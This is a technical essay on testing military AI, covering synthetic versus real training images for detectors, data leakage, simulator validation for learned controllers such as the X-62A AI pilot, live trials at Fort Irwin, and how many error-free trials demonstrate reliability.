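For a fair comparison, the three copies need the same network, the same starting weights and similar amounts of training. The real-only copy should also get every improvement developers would normally make, such as cropping, flipping and recolouring the photographs to add variety. IQT Labs' *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 1* found that, for rare objects, augmenting the real images strategically was nearly as effective as adding synthetic ones. If a supplier compares its product with a carelessly trained real-only model, $\Delta$ will include gains that the buyer could have achieved with very little effort.

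A test report should also count every real image that influenced a model. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, the TNO researchers trained some detectors on 8 real images for each of 15 vehicle types, 120 in total. They used another 150 real images to choose the best version of each detector, including the one trained only on rendered images. This is ordinary tuning and does not contaminate the test, but a project with only 120 real images could not have done it.

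### Keeping the test data separate

Leakage occurs when information about the test images reaches the model or its developers before the test. A common cause is splitting video frames at random. If a team puts 80 per cent of the frames in the training set and 20 per cent in the test set, the chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is $0.2^2$, or 4 per cent. The other 96 per cent of test frames have a near-duplicate in the training set, so the detector can score well by memorising.

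Keeping each recording whole when splitting the data removes near-duplicates across the split, but two recordings of the same truck in the same field on the same afternoon still have a lot in common. The team should therefore split by site, day and individual vehicle. Testing at a new site shows whether the detector relies on a familiar background. A new day brings different light, weather and mud, and a second tank of the same type has its own dents, stowage and paint.

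Holding out whole vehicles, sites and days uses up data quickly. Suppose a team films five tanks at each of four sites on each of six days, then holds out one tank, one site and one day. Only $\frac15\times\frac14\times\frac16=\frac{1}{120}$ of the footage is new in all three respects. Half of it, $\frac45\times\frac34\times\frac56$, contains nothing held out and can be used for training. The rest mixes old and new, so it belongs in neither set, although footage of a familiar tank at the new site is useful for measuring the effect of the site alone. The team would waste less footage by choosing a few test vehicles in advance and filming them only at a separate site on separate days.

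*Archangel* (Shen, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a US Army Research Laboratory project on detecting people from drones, shows that a weaker split between training and test data can hide a drop in performance on real people. The researchers filmed clothed mannequins in 11 flight trials, using five for training and six for testing. They also tested on footage of real people, filmed with a different drone and camera. Training on the mannequin footage raised the score on the other mannequin trials, but too much of it tended to lower the score on real people. Tests on the mannequin trials alone would have shown only the improvement. The researchers think the detectors had begun to learn features peculiar to the mannequin footage.

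Leakage can also happen when no test images enter the training set. If developers adjust a simulated tank's fuel drums, paint and surroundings until its images match recordings from the test set, the simulator will contain details that nobody would have about an enemy's tank.

SAMPLE, a public collection of paired real and simulated SAR images, has this weakness because its makers used detailed records of the real vehicles to make the simulated ones match. Camus and colleagues report that another team trained a model on the simulated images and reached almost 95 per cent accuracy on the real ones. In their own earlier work, accuracy fell to 66 per cent in a slightly less favourable scenario. SAMPLE is also easy because it covers only 70 degrees of the circle around each vehicle and leaves out the views from straight ahead, behind and the side, which may be the hardest. Leakage may not account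 for the whole 29-point fall, but the 95 per cent figure clearly doesn't show how accurate a model would be in an operation against vehicles that nobody has measured.

Developers can also tune a simulator to the test set by using test scores to choose its settings. In their 2026 study, Camus and colleagues generated training images at several ray densities, tested the resulting classifiers on real images from MSTAR, and chose a density partly based on the results. Accuracy hardly changed across the finer settings, so this one choice probably added little to the final score, but dozens of such choices would inflate it.

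A single-blind test prevents this by keeping the test data from the people who build the simulator and train the model. Camus and colleagues ran such a test with different vehicles, radar and viewing angles, and report results similar to those on MSTAR. These results are better evidence for their method than another point of accuracy on MSTAR would be.

Photographs from the web are a poor choice for a held-out set because an image generator or a pre-trained detector may have been trained on them, and the team usually can't check. Photographs that the team took and never published avoid this problem.

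### What the camera experiments found

Detection studies often report mAP50, a form of mean average precision that counts a predicted box $A$ as correct if it overlaps the true box $B$ well enough:

$$\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}\ge 0.5$$

Under mAP50, a predicted box of the right size still counts as correct if it is off by a third of the vehicle's length. A high score therefore shows that a detector finds and classifies vehicles, but not that it locates them precisely.

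Two defence studies ran all three parts of the comparison. The TNO team tested its detectors on 449 real photographs of the 15 vehicle types. The other study, *Exploring Syn-to-Real Domain Adaptation for Military Target Detection* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2025), was a collaboration between the South Korean university KAIST and the defence company LIG Nex1. The researchers used the game engine Unreal Engine to make 5,996 images of six kinds of object, including tanks, drones and soldiers. They also had 600 real images for training and 174 for testing. The table gives mAP50 on real images, out of 100. The TNO figures are for its 2,250 rendered images.

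| Experiment | Synthetic only | Real only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNO, 8 real images per type | 26.6 | 62.9 | 77.8 |
| TNO, 24 real images per type | 26.6 | 83.1 | 87.9 |
| Jeong and colleagues, 600 real images | 15.3 | 80.4 | 80.1 |

The detectors trained only on synthetic images did badly in both studies. Jeong and colleagues also report a score of 99.2 for training on synthetic images alone, but they apparently tested that detector on more synthetic images.

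In the TNO study, adding rendered images raised the score by 14.9 points when the detector had 8 real images per type, but by only 4.8 when it had 24. Increasing the real images from 8 to 24 per type took 240 more photographs and raised the score by 20.2 points without any rendered images. On this test, 240 photographs helped more than 2,250 rendered images. A project should find out what a few hundred more photographs would cost before it pays for a large synthetic dataset.

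When photographs are unobtainable, synthetic images can partly replace them. With 8 real images per type, the model trained on TNO's best mixture scored 82.7, almost the same as a model trained on 24 real images per type without synthetic data. The mixture combined the photographs, the renderings and images that the generator FLUX had made from the outlines of 3D models.

Scores from training on synthetic images alone were a poor guide to which images would be most useful when mixed with real ones. With 8 real images per type, text-prompted FLUX images alone scored 48.8, compared with 26.6 for rendered images. But when the team added each kind to the same photographs, the rendered images scored 77.8 and the FLUX images 70.9. The researchers think the rendered images covered shapes and viewpoints better. FLUX had also learned each vehicle from those same photographs, so its images probably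 added less new information.

In the Korean result, training on synthetic images and then real ones beat training on real images alone by 51.5 to 46.2 on the paper's stricter score, even though $\Delta$ is slightly negative. A single average would have hidden that artillery fell from 45.7 to 41.3 on that score while soldiers improved from 18.4 to 29.1. Artillery may have fallen because the synthetic set contained only 695 artillery pieces, against more than 2,300 examples of every other kind. The team couldn't find enough suitable 3D models of artillery.

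In *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition*, Felter, Sustaita and Starling (2024) of the US Military Academy at West Point compared ways to combine real and synthetic training images. They collected 508 real aerial images of tanks for training, mostly from the war in Ukraine, added either 1,254 Unreal Engine images or 810 Stable Diffusion images, and tested on 183 real images. Both kinds of synthetic image improved performance by roughly 10 per cent. The best detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.72 out of 1, whether the team mixed the real and synthetic images or trained on the synthetic ones first. Training on the real images first brought no significant improvement, probably because the last stage of training fitted the detector to synthetic images rather than real ones.

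The study does not settle which generator is better. With most training methods, the Stable Diffusion images helped more on the 193 tuning images, but the Unreal Engine images helped more on the test images. The researchers drew both sets at random from the same collection, so the ranking could easily change again with another 183 photographs. The random split could also have caused leakage if several images came from the same video.

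### Why the radar scores look so much higher

The French radar classifiers scored far higher than the camera detectors without any real training images. In 2025 Camus and colleagues trained classifiers on images of ten vehicle types from their two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa, and tested them on MSTAR. Accuracy was 80.58 per cent after training on MOCEM images, 86.35 per cent with Salsa images, and 87.91 per cent with both.

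The team had downloaded one 3D model per vehicle type and had not adjusted it to match the test vehicles, so the SAMPLE problem does not apply. The gain from combining the simulators is modest, about 50 of the 3,203 test images. The difference between the two simulators is more striking because they used the same 3D models and training method. Without real images, a project that used only MOCEM could not have known that another simulator would cut its errors by nearly a third.

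In many of the remaining errors, the classifier confused similar vehicles. It labelled 20.4 per cent of the T-72 images as the T-62, an older tank of similar size. If both types count as one class, main battle tanks, overall accuracy rises to 92.14 per cent. A commander who only needs to know whether there are tanks in a wood could reasonably use that figure, but an analyst counting an enemy's newer tanks would need the one that keeps the two types separate.

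The 2026 study reached 86 per cent accuracy on real images after training on 21,600 images from Salsa alone. With 648,000 images, which gave every view 30 different ground surfaces, Camus and colleagues reached 87 per cent, and part of the gain came from averaging five classifiers. They also tested on simulated copies of the MSTAR test images, altered to make them harder. Accuracy on these averaged 93.59 per cent, more than 6 points higher than on the real images, even though the simulated test was designed to imitate the reality gap.

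These results do not show that simulated radar is better than rendered photographs. Each MSTAR image contains one vehicle near the centre, and the classifier only has to choose one of ten names, so random guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The camera detectors had to find the vehicles as well. The French team also knew the characteristics of the MSTAR radar and simulated them, whereas photographs from the web come from many different cameras.

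Neither French study includes a model trained only on real data, so neither measures $\Delta$. This fits their purpose of recognising vehicles for which no real radar images exist. Camus and colleagues suggest that real measurements are more useful for adjusting the simulator or validating the classifier than for training. In the camera experiments, however, a handful of real training images improved the detectors enormously. Both could be right, since the simulated radar images were much closer to real ones from the start.

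### Angles and poses missing from the training data

A model can score well overall and still hardly work in a particular condition. For example, the US Army Research Laboratory found that detectors do worse from overhead, a finding Deng describes. In *Validation of object detection in UAV-based images using synthetic data*, Lee, Conover and colleagues (2022) tested three detectors trained on ordinary ground-level photographs. The test images showed computer-generated people in a desert, with a virtual camera circling each person at different heights and distances.

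At a given height, the detectors did better when the camera moved further out, even though the person looked smaller. At 50 metres up, for example, increasing the circle's radius from 5 metres to 30 increases the distance to the person from about 50 metres to 58. It also changes the view from almost straight down to about 60 degrees below the horizontal, which is closer to the views the detectors had trained on.

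Lee and colleagues measured all this on synthetic images, so their experiment shows where to look for a weakness but not how large it is in the field. They also found that people lying down were especially hard to detect, and the *Archangel* experiments support this with real people. Those detectors had first trained on a large photograph collection in which about 85 per cent of the people were standing. When Shen and colleagues added computer-generated people in all three poses to the training data, detection of real people lying down improved significantly. It fell drastically when they removed the lying figures, but changed little when they removed the standing or kneeling ones.

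A search-and-rescue drone with the original detector could therefore have scored well on average and still missed the injured people it was looking for. A test report for any drone should give the results for each combination of height, distance and pose, and the number of real images behind each result.

### Ways to narrow the gap

Developers whose model scores poorly on real images can vary the synthetic data more widely, train the model further on real images, or change the ratio of synthetic to real images. The test report should explain what they did, because each remedy can fail differently.

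With domain randomisation, training minimises the average error over a wide range of simulator settings. If $\xi$ stands for settings such as noise and background, and $p(\xi)$ for the range from which the software draws them, that average is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{sim}(\xi)}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\Big]$$

The French team's software randomly changes the resolution, background, sensor noise and vehicle position. The 2025 version also deletes some of the brightest points in the vehicle's echo, so that the classifier can't identify a tank from one strong reflection. In the 2026 tests on simulated images, classifiers trained on one ground surface lost an average of 3.67 percentage points on other surfaces, and training on all nine surfaces largely removed this loss.

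Randomisation helps only with the factors that developers vary. Camus and colleagues had not yet varied the turret angle, the removable fuel tanks or nearby trees. A reviewer should therefore ask for a list of the randomised settings and their ranges, and compare it with the operating conditions. Any condition missing from the list needs its own real test images.

The French team combines randomisation with adversarial training, which makes small changes to each training image in the direction that most increases the model's error:

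$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits how much each pixel can change, and the model must also give the right answer for the altered image $x'$. In *Simulation: The Great Enabler?*, presented at the 2022 MESAS conference, Liegl and colleagues (2023) used both methods for recognising armoured fighting vehicles. They blended their images with fractals, intricate patterns that resemble many kinds of military camouflage. Their pipeline lets them switch each step on or off and measure its effect on accuracy and robustness separately. This is good practice because some steps in a combination may have no effect.

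Fine-tuning means training a model on synthetic images first and then on real ones, so that the real images determine the final adjustments to its parameters. The *Archangel* mannequins show that a model can adapt to one real collection and get worse on others. A fine-tuned model therefore needs test images from a site and camera not used in fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning doesn't need elaborate labels. Jeong and colleagues tested a method that uses the names of the objects in each real image but no bounding boxes. It reached an mAP50 of 73.3, compared with 15.3 without adaptation and 80.4 with full training on real data. Four methods that used real images without labels scored between 10.6 and 13.8, worse than no adaptation. The comparison is a little unfair because the label-free methods used a different network that started from random weights. Still, a supplier who claims to have closed the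 gap with unlabelled footage should have to prove it on the project's own test set.

Other developers alter the synthetic images themselves to look more real. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring the Impact of Synthetic Data for Aerial-view Human Detection* that the quality of the result depends partly on which real images serve as the reference, so those images must stay out of the test set too.

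The mixing ratio is the proportion of real to synthetic images in training. If a team pools 120 real images with 2,250 rendered ones, the real images make up only 5 per cent of the training data. The TNO researchers repeated the real images until each source contributed about half, so each real image was used about 19 times for every pass through the rendered ones.

Shen and colleagues tested whether such balancing helps. They combined mannequin sets of various sizes with about 4,600 synthetic images, all showing the same computer-generated person in the same desert. When the synthetic images heavily outnumbered the real ones, the two larger detectors got worse at finding people who were standing or kneeling. Using equal numbers greatly reduced this decline. For the smallest detector, an equal mix was always at least about as good as the best alternative. Trained on only 2 per cent of the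 mannequin footage and an equal number of synthetic images, it scored about 30 points higher (out of 100) on real people than the original detector.

Equal shares are a sensible starting point, but these two studies don't show that they're best for every project. A varied synthetic set might warrant a larger share than one showing a single person in one desert. The team can try several ratios on its tuning data. The report should give the ratio used in training, which can differ from the ratio of files in the folders.

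### How far the benchmarks apply to the field

Across the camera experiments, training on synthetic images alone produced a poor detector, and adding synthetic images to real ones helped most when the real images were few or lacked a particular view. In the French work, synthetic-only training did much better on a narrower radar task. All these conclusions depend on small test sets that differ from field conditions in ways that usually make the task easier.

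MSTAR, which dates from 1996, is the best-known example. Its standard test contains 3,203 images of ten vehicle types, but only about 14 individual vehicles. It includes three versions each of the BMP-2 and the T-72, and one version of each other type. Adding a thousand images of the same 14 vehicles would do little to show how a model performs on a fifteenth with different equipment. The vehicles also stood in the open on flat ground, apparently all in one field, and a single type of radar recorded them.

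The test is even easier for a model trained on MSTAR's real images. The standard training images show the vehicles from 17 degrees above the horizontal, and the test images show the same types from 15 degrees. A high score shows that the classifier can handle a 2-degree change. The test is harder for models trained only on synthetic data, because their training included no real images from that field.

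MSTAR is still useful for comparing methods. If one simulator beats another by 6 points, all else equal, that is a reason to try it first. A classifier that fails on MSTAR is also unlikely to work on vehicles under trees. But no statistical correction can turn a score of 87 per cent on MSTAR into an estimate of accuracy in a war, because the test contains no camouflage, damage or enemy deception from which to estimate their effects.

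Photographs from the web have a different bias, because people tend to photograph military vehicles close up and in good light. The TNO researchers note that their images are mostly close views in which the vehicle is easy to find. They also suspect that FLUX's tendency to produce frontal, close-range pictures happened to suit this test set. In images taken from a drone at 400 metres, vehicles would appear small and from a steep angle, and the ranking of the training methods could change.

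None of these experiments measures how often a detector marks civilian vehicles as military. The ten-type radar classifier has no "none of these" output, so it would label an image of a bus as one of its ten types. The published scores therefore don't show whether the hypothetical reconnaissance drone would meet its limit of falsely marking at most 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. The project has to collect its own footage of buses, tractors and ambulances, in the places and at the heights where the drone will fly.

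## Validating the simulator when behaviour is learned in simulation

A team can test a detector on held-out photographs, whatever images it learned from. A control system is harder to test because each of its actions changes what happens next, so the team has to run it on the real machine or in a simulator. Real tests are few and expensive, so most teams will want to count simulated ones as evidence, and must first show that the simulator is accurate enough.

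### How training finds a simulator's errors

For any policy $\pi$, the return in simulation is the real return plus the performance gap, written here with its sign as an error $e(\pi)$:

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)=J_{\text{real}}(\pi)+e(\pi)$$

Training maximises the left-hand side. A policy can increase it by flying better or by exploiting a larger simulator error in its favour, and both earn the same reward.

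Suppose a team trains 1,000 policies that would all perform equally well in the real world. The simulator scores some too high and others too low, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. If the team picks the policy with the highest simulated score, that score will be about 16 points too high on average. A simulator can therefore be accurate on average across all the policies and still greatly overrate the one the team selects.

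A simulator can therefore reproduce every manoeuvre flown by a human pilot and still give misleading results for a trained policy. If it leaves out the drop in battery voltage under load, for example, training doesn't penalise a policy for saving its hardest climb until the battery is nearly empty. Engineers need to compare the simulator with real flights by the trained policy, and repeat the comparison after retraining, because the new policy may exploit a different error.

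Shield AI (2025), which supplied AI pilots for the US Air Force's X-62A test aircraft, reports that pilots noticed in flight that the AI closed in too aggressively when lining up a gun shot. They recommended limiting the closing speed according to the distance to the other aircraft. Engineers added that constraint to the training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety. The cause could have been inaccurate flight physics or a reward that put too little weight on danger. In either case, a constraint on the policy doesn't correct the simulator, so another policy could exploit the same weakness in a different way.

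### Which simulators need accreditation

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) adds stricter rules to those of Instruction 5000.61 for simulators whose results replace live data in operational or live-fire testing. The manual doesn't cover a simulator that a contractor uses only for training, which is reasonable as long as testers don't rely on the same simulator.

The Department of Defense's *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Models and Simulations* (2008), known as MIL-STD-3022, provides standard templates for four documents. The accreditation plan sets the criteria, and the verification and validation plan explains how the team will gather the evidence. The verification and validation report gives the results and the simulator's limitations, and the accreditation report covers the final assessment. For operational tests, the military's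 operational test agency, rather than the developer, accredits the simulator. The agency has to set its criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept.

### Validation step by step

Suppose the hypothetical reconnaissance drone has a controller that learned in simulation to follow a road. The team first states the simulator's intended use in specific terms, such as predicting how far the drone strays from its route over open country, at a height of 100 metres and in winds up to 10 metres per second, to help decide whether to field it. "Testing the controller" would be too vague. The test agency will accept the simulator if its average prediction is within 0.5 metres of the real average.

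Next, the team chooses its reference trials, the real flights that the simulator must reproduce. These should span the conditions of the intended use, not just calm mornings at a nearby site. The manual forbids validating a simulator with the data that engineers used to create, fit or train it. If they estimated the drone's drag from last month's flights, they need new flights to check the simulator.

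The team then records its prediction before flying, because engineers who already know the result can adjust drag, motor delay and gust strength until the simulator reproduces almost any flight. The wind on the day won't match the plan exactly, so the team should freeze the simulator before the flight and afterwards enter only the measured wind.

Suppose the drone makes ten flights at each of three wind speeds, and its deviation from the route varies between flights with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. The simulator has run thousands of times, so the average deviation in simulation has almost no random error.

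| Wind | Predicted deviation | Measured deviation | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.6 m | 0.7 m | 0.1 m (−0.19 to 0.39) |
| 6 m/s | 1.4 m | 1.6 m | 0.2 m (−0.09 to 0.49) |
| 10 m/s | 2.5 m | 3.9 m | 1.4 m (1.11 to 1.69) |

The intervals come from the usual formula for an average of $n$ flights with standard deviation $s$. For a wind of 6 metres per second, it gives:

$$\bar d\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}=0.2\pm2.26\times\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{10}}=0.2\pm0.29$$

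The simulator passes at the two lower wind speeds because the whole interval lies within 0.5 metres of zero. Requiring only that the difference be "not statistically significant" would be a weaker criterion, since a team could make a pass more likely by making fewer flights. With only three flights at 6 metres per second, for example, the interval would run from about −0.8 to 1.2 metres. The difference would not be significant because the interval includes zero, yet the real error could be more than twice the limit. The manual calls for calculating in advance how many trials are enough.

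At 10 metres per second the error is systematic, meaning that more flights would measure it more precisely without making it smaller.

Finally, the test agency sets the region in which testers may rely on the simulator. In this case the region should stop at 6 metres per second, because nobody has flown between 6 and 10 and the error grows sharply somewhere in that range. Under the manual, missing live data can prevent accreditation for part of the operating range. Testers can combine simulated and live results statistically, but only where they have evidence that the simulator is valid.

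The manual allows some extrapolation from physical laws if the team understands the limits and quantifies the uncertainty. Engineers know how thinner air reduces lift, so they may be able to predict performance at a somewhat higher altitude, but they have no comparably simple law for gusts behind a block of flats.

When live data is scarce, the manual also lets teams validate parts of a model, and the connections between them, separately. For instance, a laboratory can test the motor and the propeller. Older guidance from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, prioritises checking that the parts and the environment work together realistically. This is particularly useful for learned behaviour because small errors in different parts can add up. If the simulated motor is slightly too strong and the simulated sensor slightly too fast, a policy may learn to turn later than the real drone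 can.

The engineers can now use the flights at 10 metres per second to improve their model of gusts, and check it on new flights. They should also record how much simulated time the policy spends outside the accredited region. If a retrained policy banks more steeply than the drone did in any reference flight, its score depends on physics that nobody has checked.

### From pure simulation to live trials

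Teams usually approach live flight in stages. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, describes how teams working on the X-62A moved from software-in-the-loop to hardware-in-the-loop simulation, and then to flight.

In software-in-the-loop testing, the control software runs on ordinary computers and flies a simulated aircraft. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the software runs on the aircraft's own computer. The simulator sends that computer the readings the aircraft's sensors would produce and calculates how the aircraft would respond to the computer's commands.

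| Stage | What it adds | What it can reveal | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The control software | Coding errors, poor tactics against simulated opponents | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop | The aircraft's computer and some other equipment | Delays, overload, lost messages | Wrong aerodynamics |
| Live flight, simulated opponent | The aircraft and real air | Errors in the flight physics | Trouble finding a real opponent |
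| Live flight, real opponent | A second aircraft | Dangerous closing speeds, unexpected human moves | Tactics that the test rules forbid |
| Field exercise | Ordinary users, terrain, jamming | Overheating, lost links, misuse | The actual enemy's choices |

The fixed-wing interceptor shows the value of the second stage. It trained on more frequent readings than earlier flights had delivered, and a hardware-in-the-loop test with the real data links could have exposed that mismatch on the ground. The test would not have shown whether the simulated drag was right, because the simulator would still have been calculating the motion.

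### The X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat aircraft that flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. In 2025, Search described it as the only aircraft to have demonstrated live autonomous air combat at high performance.

The AI pilots learned in simulation. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, AI pilots fought one another in simulated F-16s, and the winner then defeated an experienced human pilot in a simulator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one entry that learned separate policies for different parts of a fight and switched between them.

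Live flights followed in December 2022, when ACE and an Air Force Research Laboratory programme made 12 flights in 16 days, according to Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. The laboratory's AI fought simulated opponents beyond visual range, while ACE's did so at close range. Engineers could switch between AIs in minutes, and the laboratory's team could update its AI with flight data and fly the new version within hours. An official credited the aircraft's safety trip system for this pace. A safety pilot was always on board to take over.

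The programme had planned to fly smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage, saving a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The programme manager said the flights had no major problems but showed "some differences" from the simulated results.

DefenseScoop (2024) reports that ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and that its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The flights therefore tested a series of versions and can't be counted as 21 trials of the final one. They are good evidence that the team could find and fix problems without losing an aircraft, but weak evidence of how reliable the finished AI was.

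In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) says the team began with defensive manoeuvres before moving to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, leaving a safety pilot little time to correct a mistake. The pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the aircraft while the AI fought a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

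The official accounts omit most of what an outside evaluator would need. DARPA's announcement does not describe the differences between simulation and flight. Kohler gives neither the number of dogfights nor the winners, and the statement about the safety switch covers the dogfights but not the other flights. Without the simulator's predictions and the corresponding flight measurements, outsiders can't judge how good the simulator was.

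The AI also had an easier task than a pilot in combat. According to Search, it received the opponent's position and movements as data, so it did not have to find the opponent with radar or cameras. The tests did not include a contested environment or an uncooperative adversary. They showed that an AI trained in simulation could fly and manoeuvre a fighter, but not that it could find and fight an enemy who was hiding or jamming its sensors.

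Later programmes address some of these omissions. Search describes Air Force plans to fly AI in F-16s with operational sensors under the VENOM programme, and DARPA's AIR programme for fights with several aircraft and incomplete information. In December 2025 Raytheon announced a contract to equip the X-62A with a PhantomStrike radar, according to The Aviationist (2026). The radar could eventually let testers include the sensor errors that ACE left out.

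Lockheed Martin's Have Remy project tested a missile-evasion AI on the X-62A, according to The Aviationist. The company says its engineers developed, debugged and tested updates in hours, and fed lessons from live flights directly back into the AI. This speed is useful, but each new version still needs its own validation flight.

### What live trials added at Fort Irwin

Project Convergence-Capstone 6, a US Army exercise, ran from 20 to 29 July 2026 at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. Nearly 10,000 troops from the United States and four allies evaluated more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations against an opposing force, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Sky News Arabia, reported temperatures of about 43°C, while Hürriyet cites a peak of 50.5°C from The Telegraph.

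The heat caused much of the trouble. Soldiers told DefenseScoop that Anduril's Bolt-M drone overheated if it hovered too long while searching for targets (*More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, 2026). Anduril acknowledged the problem and said it was working on the drone's cooling, software and operating procedures. Some drones lost their connection behind desert ridges, and jamming disrupted video until operators flew higher. Moskovsky Komsomolets, which also relayed the Journal's report, said that servers overheated too and that soldiers draped wet T-shirts over faulty antennas.

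These failures of batteries, cooling and radio links don't show that a model trained on synthetic data made bad decisions. Sky News Arabia reports that soldiers flew the drones only for limited periods and did not make full use of their autonomous functions or AI tools. The exercise therefore provided little evidence about those functions.

It did reveal conditions that a simulator for such drones should include. If hovering only drains the battery in simulation, a search policy may learn to hover over a likely hiding place for as long as possible. At Fort Irwin, hovering that long could have grounded the drone. Engineers who know about the problem can add a thermal model to the simulator and check it against temperatures from real flights.

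Live trials don't always produce clear evidence, though. Soldiers flew drones shorter distances than manufacturers advertise partly because they shared the airspace with other aircraft. Many were still learning to use the equipment, and the Army kept contractors out of the training area. When one soldier reported a 30-second delay with Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1, a company spokesman called the claim "suspect" and asked about that user's setup. Army evaluators paired soldiers' comments about the new command network with its digital logs. Drone trials need the same kind of record, with temperature, signal strength and software version for every flight, or the team won't know which part of the simulator to correct.

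### How far simulation can replace live testing

The main arguments for relying mostly on simulation are cost and scale. Search notes that the Air Force plans to acquire more than 1,000 uncrewed combat aircraft, whereas ACE needed years of work and tens of millions of dollars. A simulator can repeat a fight thousands of times, even one that ends in a collision. The Pentagon's manual allows simulation when real threats are unavailable, or when scale or safety rules out a live test.

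CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a think-tank report on testing military AI, recommends giving contractors and testers common, validated simulation tools, possibly including models of enemy threats. This would avoid paying for duplicate work and make results easier to compare. But if every contractor trains against the same enemy model, every system may inherit that model's errors. Testers should keep at least one separately developed opponent that contractors have never seen. The report also recommends adapting test safety rules for uncrewed systems, because a crash puts fewer lives at risk. That would make live trials easier, so the report gives little support for abandoning them.

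The main objection to replacing live tests is that simulated enemy behaviour can't be checked against a real trial. A team can predict how its drone will fly in a crosswind and then measure it, but it can't arrange comparison flights with an enemy air force. Instruction 5000.61 makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final validation authority for models of foreign forces. Its analysts may have good evidence on how far a missile flies or how tightly a fighter turns, but they have much less on how a commander will react to a drone he has never faced, and he may react differently a week later.

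A human opposing force helps. Hürriyet reports that Brigadier Karen Peek, who commands a British brigade, said the exercise at Fort Irwin was more demanding than a scripted simulation because the opponents were free to act. But the opponents were American soldiers, who according to the Journal were playing the Chinese army, and they may share habits with the drones' designers.

The objection is convincing for enemy behaviour, but simulation is still useful for flight physics, timing and other things the team can measure. Even for combat, a validated simulator can support a conditional claim, such as "if the opponent attacks from above, the drone escapes in 95 per cent of runs". The test report should list the result for each tactic, because a single average would require knowing how often the enemy will use each one. Teams can add to the list by searching the simulator for tactics that defeat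 the drone.

They can also invite opponents with different experience. In an exercise in Germany earlier in 2026, Ukrainian drone operators knocked an American armoured brigade out of the simulated battle, according to Sky News Arabia.

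## How many tests are enough to show reliability

A detector that misclassifies 2 per cent of civilian vehicles has a better than one in three chance of classifying 50 of them correctly in a row. Fifty error-free results are therefore weak evidence that the hypothetical reconnaissance drone meets its 1 per cent limit. Testers have to work out how many consecutive error-free results would make luck an unlikely explanation.

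### The zero-failure rule

Let $R$ be the reliability that testers want to show, meaning the chance that a single trial succeeds. If the trials are independent, a system with exactly that reliability succeeds $n$ times in a row with probability $R^n$, and a worse system does so less often. To have confidence $C$ in a clean result, testers make $n$ large enough that $R^n\le 1-C$. Taking logarithms gives the number of trials (the inequality reverses because $\ln R$ is negative):

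$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

Manufacturers know this as the success run theorem. *Deriving the Success Run Theorem* (Jose, 2023) gives a common example, in which 22 samples tested without a failure show at least 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence.

For the drone's limit on false marks, $R$ is 0.99 and $C$ is 0.95. The formula gives 298.07, so the drone must complete 299 encounters with civilian vehicles without a false mark. One encounter means one vehicle on one pass, however many frames the camera records. For the 10 per cent limit on misses, 29 armoured vehicles are enough if the detector finds them all.

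A plan can also allow one failure in exchange for more trials. The chance of getting either no failures or one must then stay below 5 per cent for a system at the limit:

$$R^n+n(1-R)R^{n-1}\le 1-C$$

A test plan that allows one error takes 473 civilian encounters or 46 armoured vehicles. Testers must choose the plan before they start. If they plan for 299 encounters, get a false mark and then run another 299, a detector whose error rate is exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and the risk of accepting it rises from 5 per cent to almost 10 per cent.

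### Good systems can fail too

The zero-failure test is the shortest, but it rejects many detectors that meet the limit. The table gives the chance of passing each test.

| True false-mark rate | 299 encounters, none allowed | 473 encounters, one allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |

A detector with half the permitted error rate fails the shorter test more than three times in four. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning* distinguishes consumer risk, the chance of accepting a bad system, from producer risk, the chance of rejecting a good one. It recommends plotting the chance of passing against the system's true reliability before choosing the length of a test. The table gives this chance for three values of true reliability.

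The same problem affects tests measured in hours. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US Air Force centre for test statistics, describes a hypothetical drone that must average at least 100 hours between failures and is meant to reach 200. Its programme office follows the "three times rule" by flying it for 300 hours and allowing one failure. If failures occur at a constant rate, passing this test shows with 80 per cent confidence that the drone meets the 100-hour minimum. But a drone that averages 200 hours has only a 56 per cent chance of passing. Raising the confidence to 95 per cent takes about 474 hours, and makes that drone even more likely to fail the test unless the plan also allows more failures.

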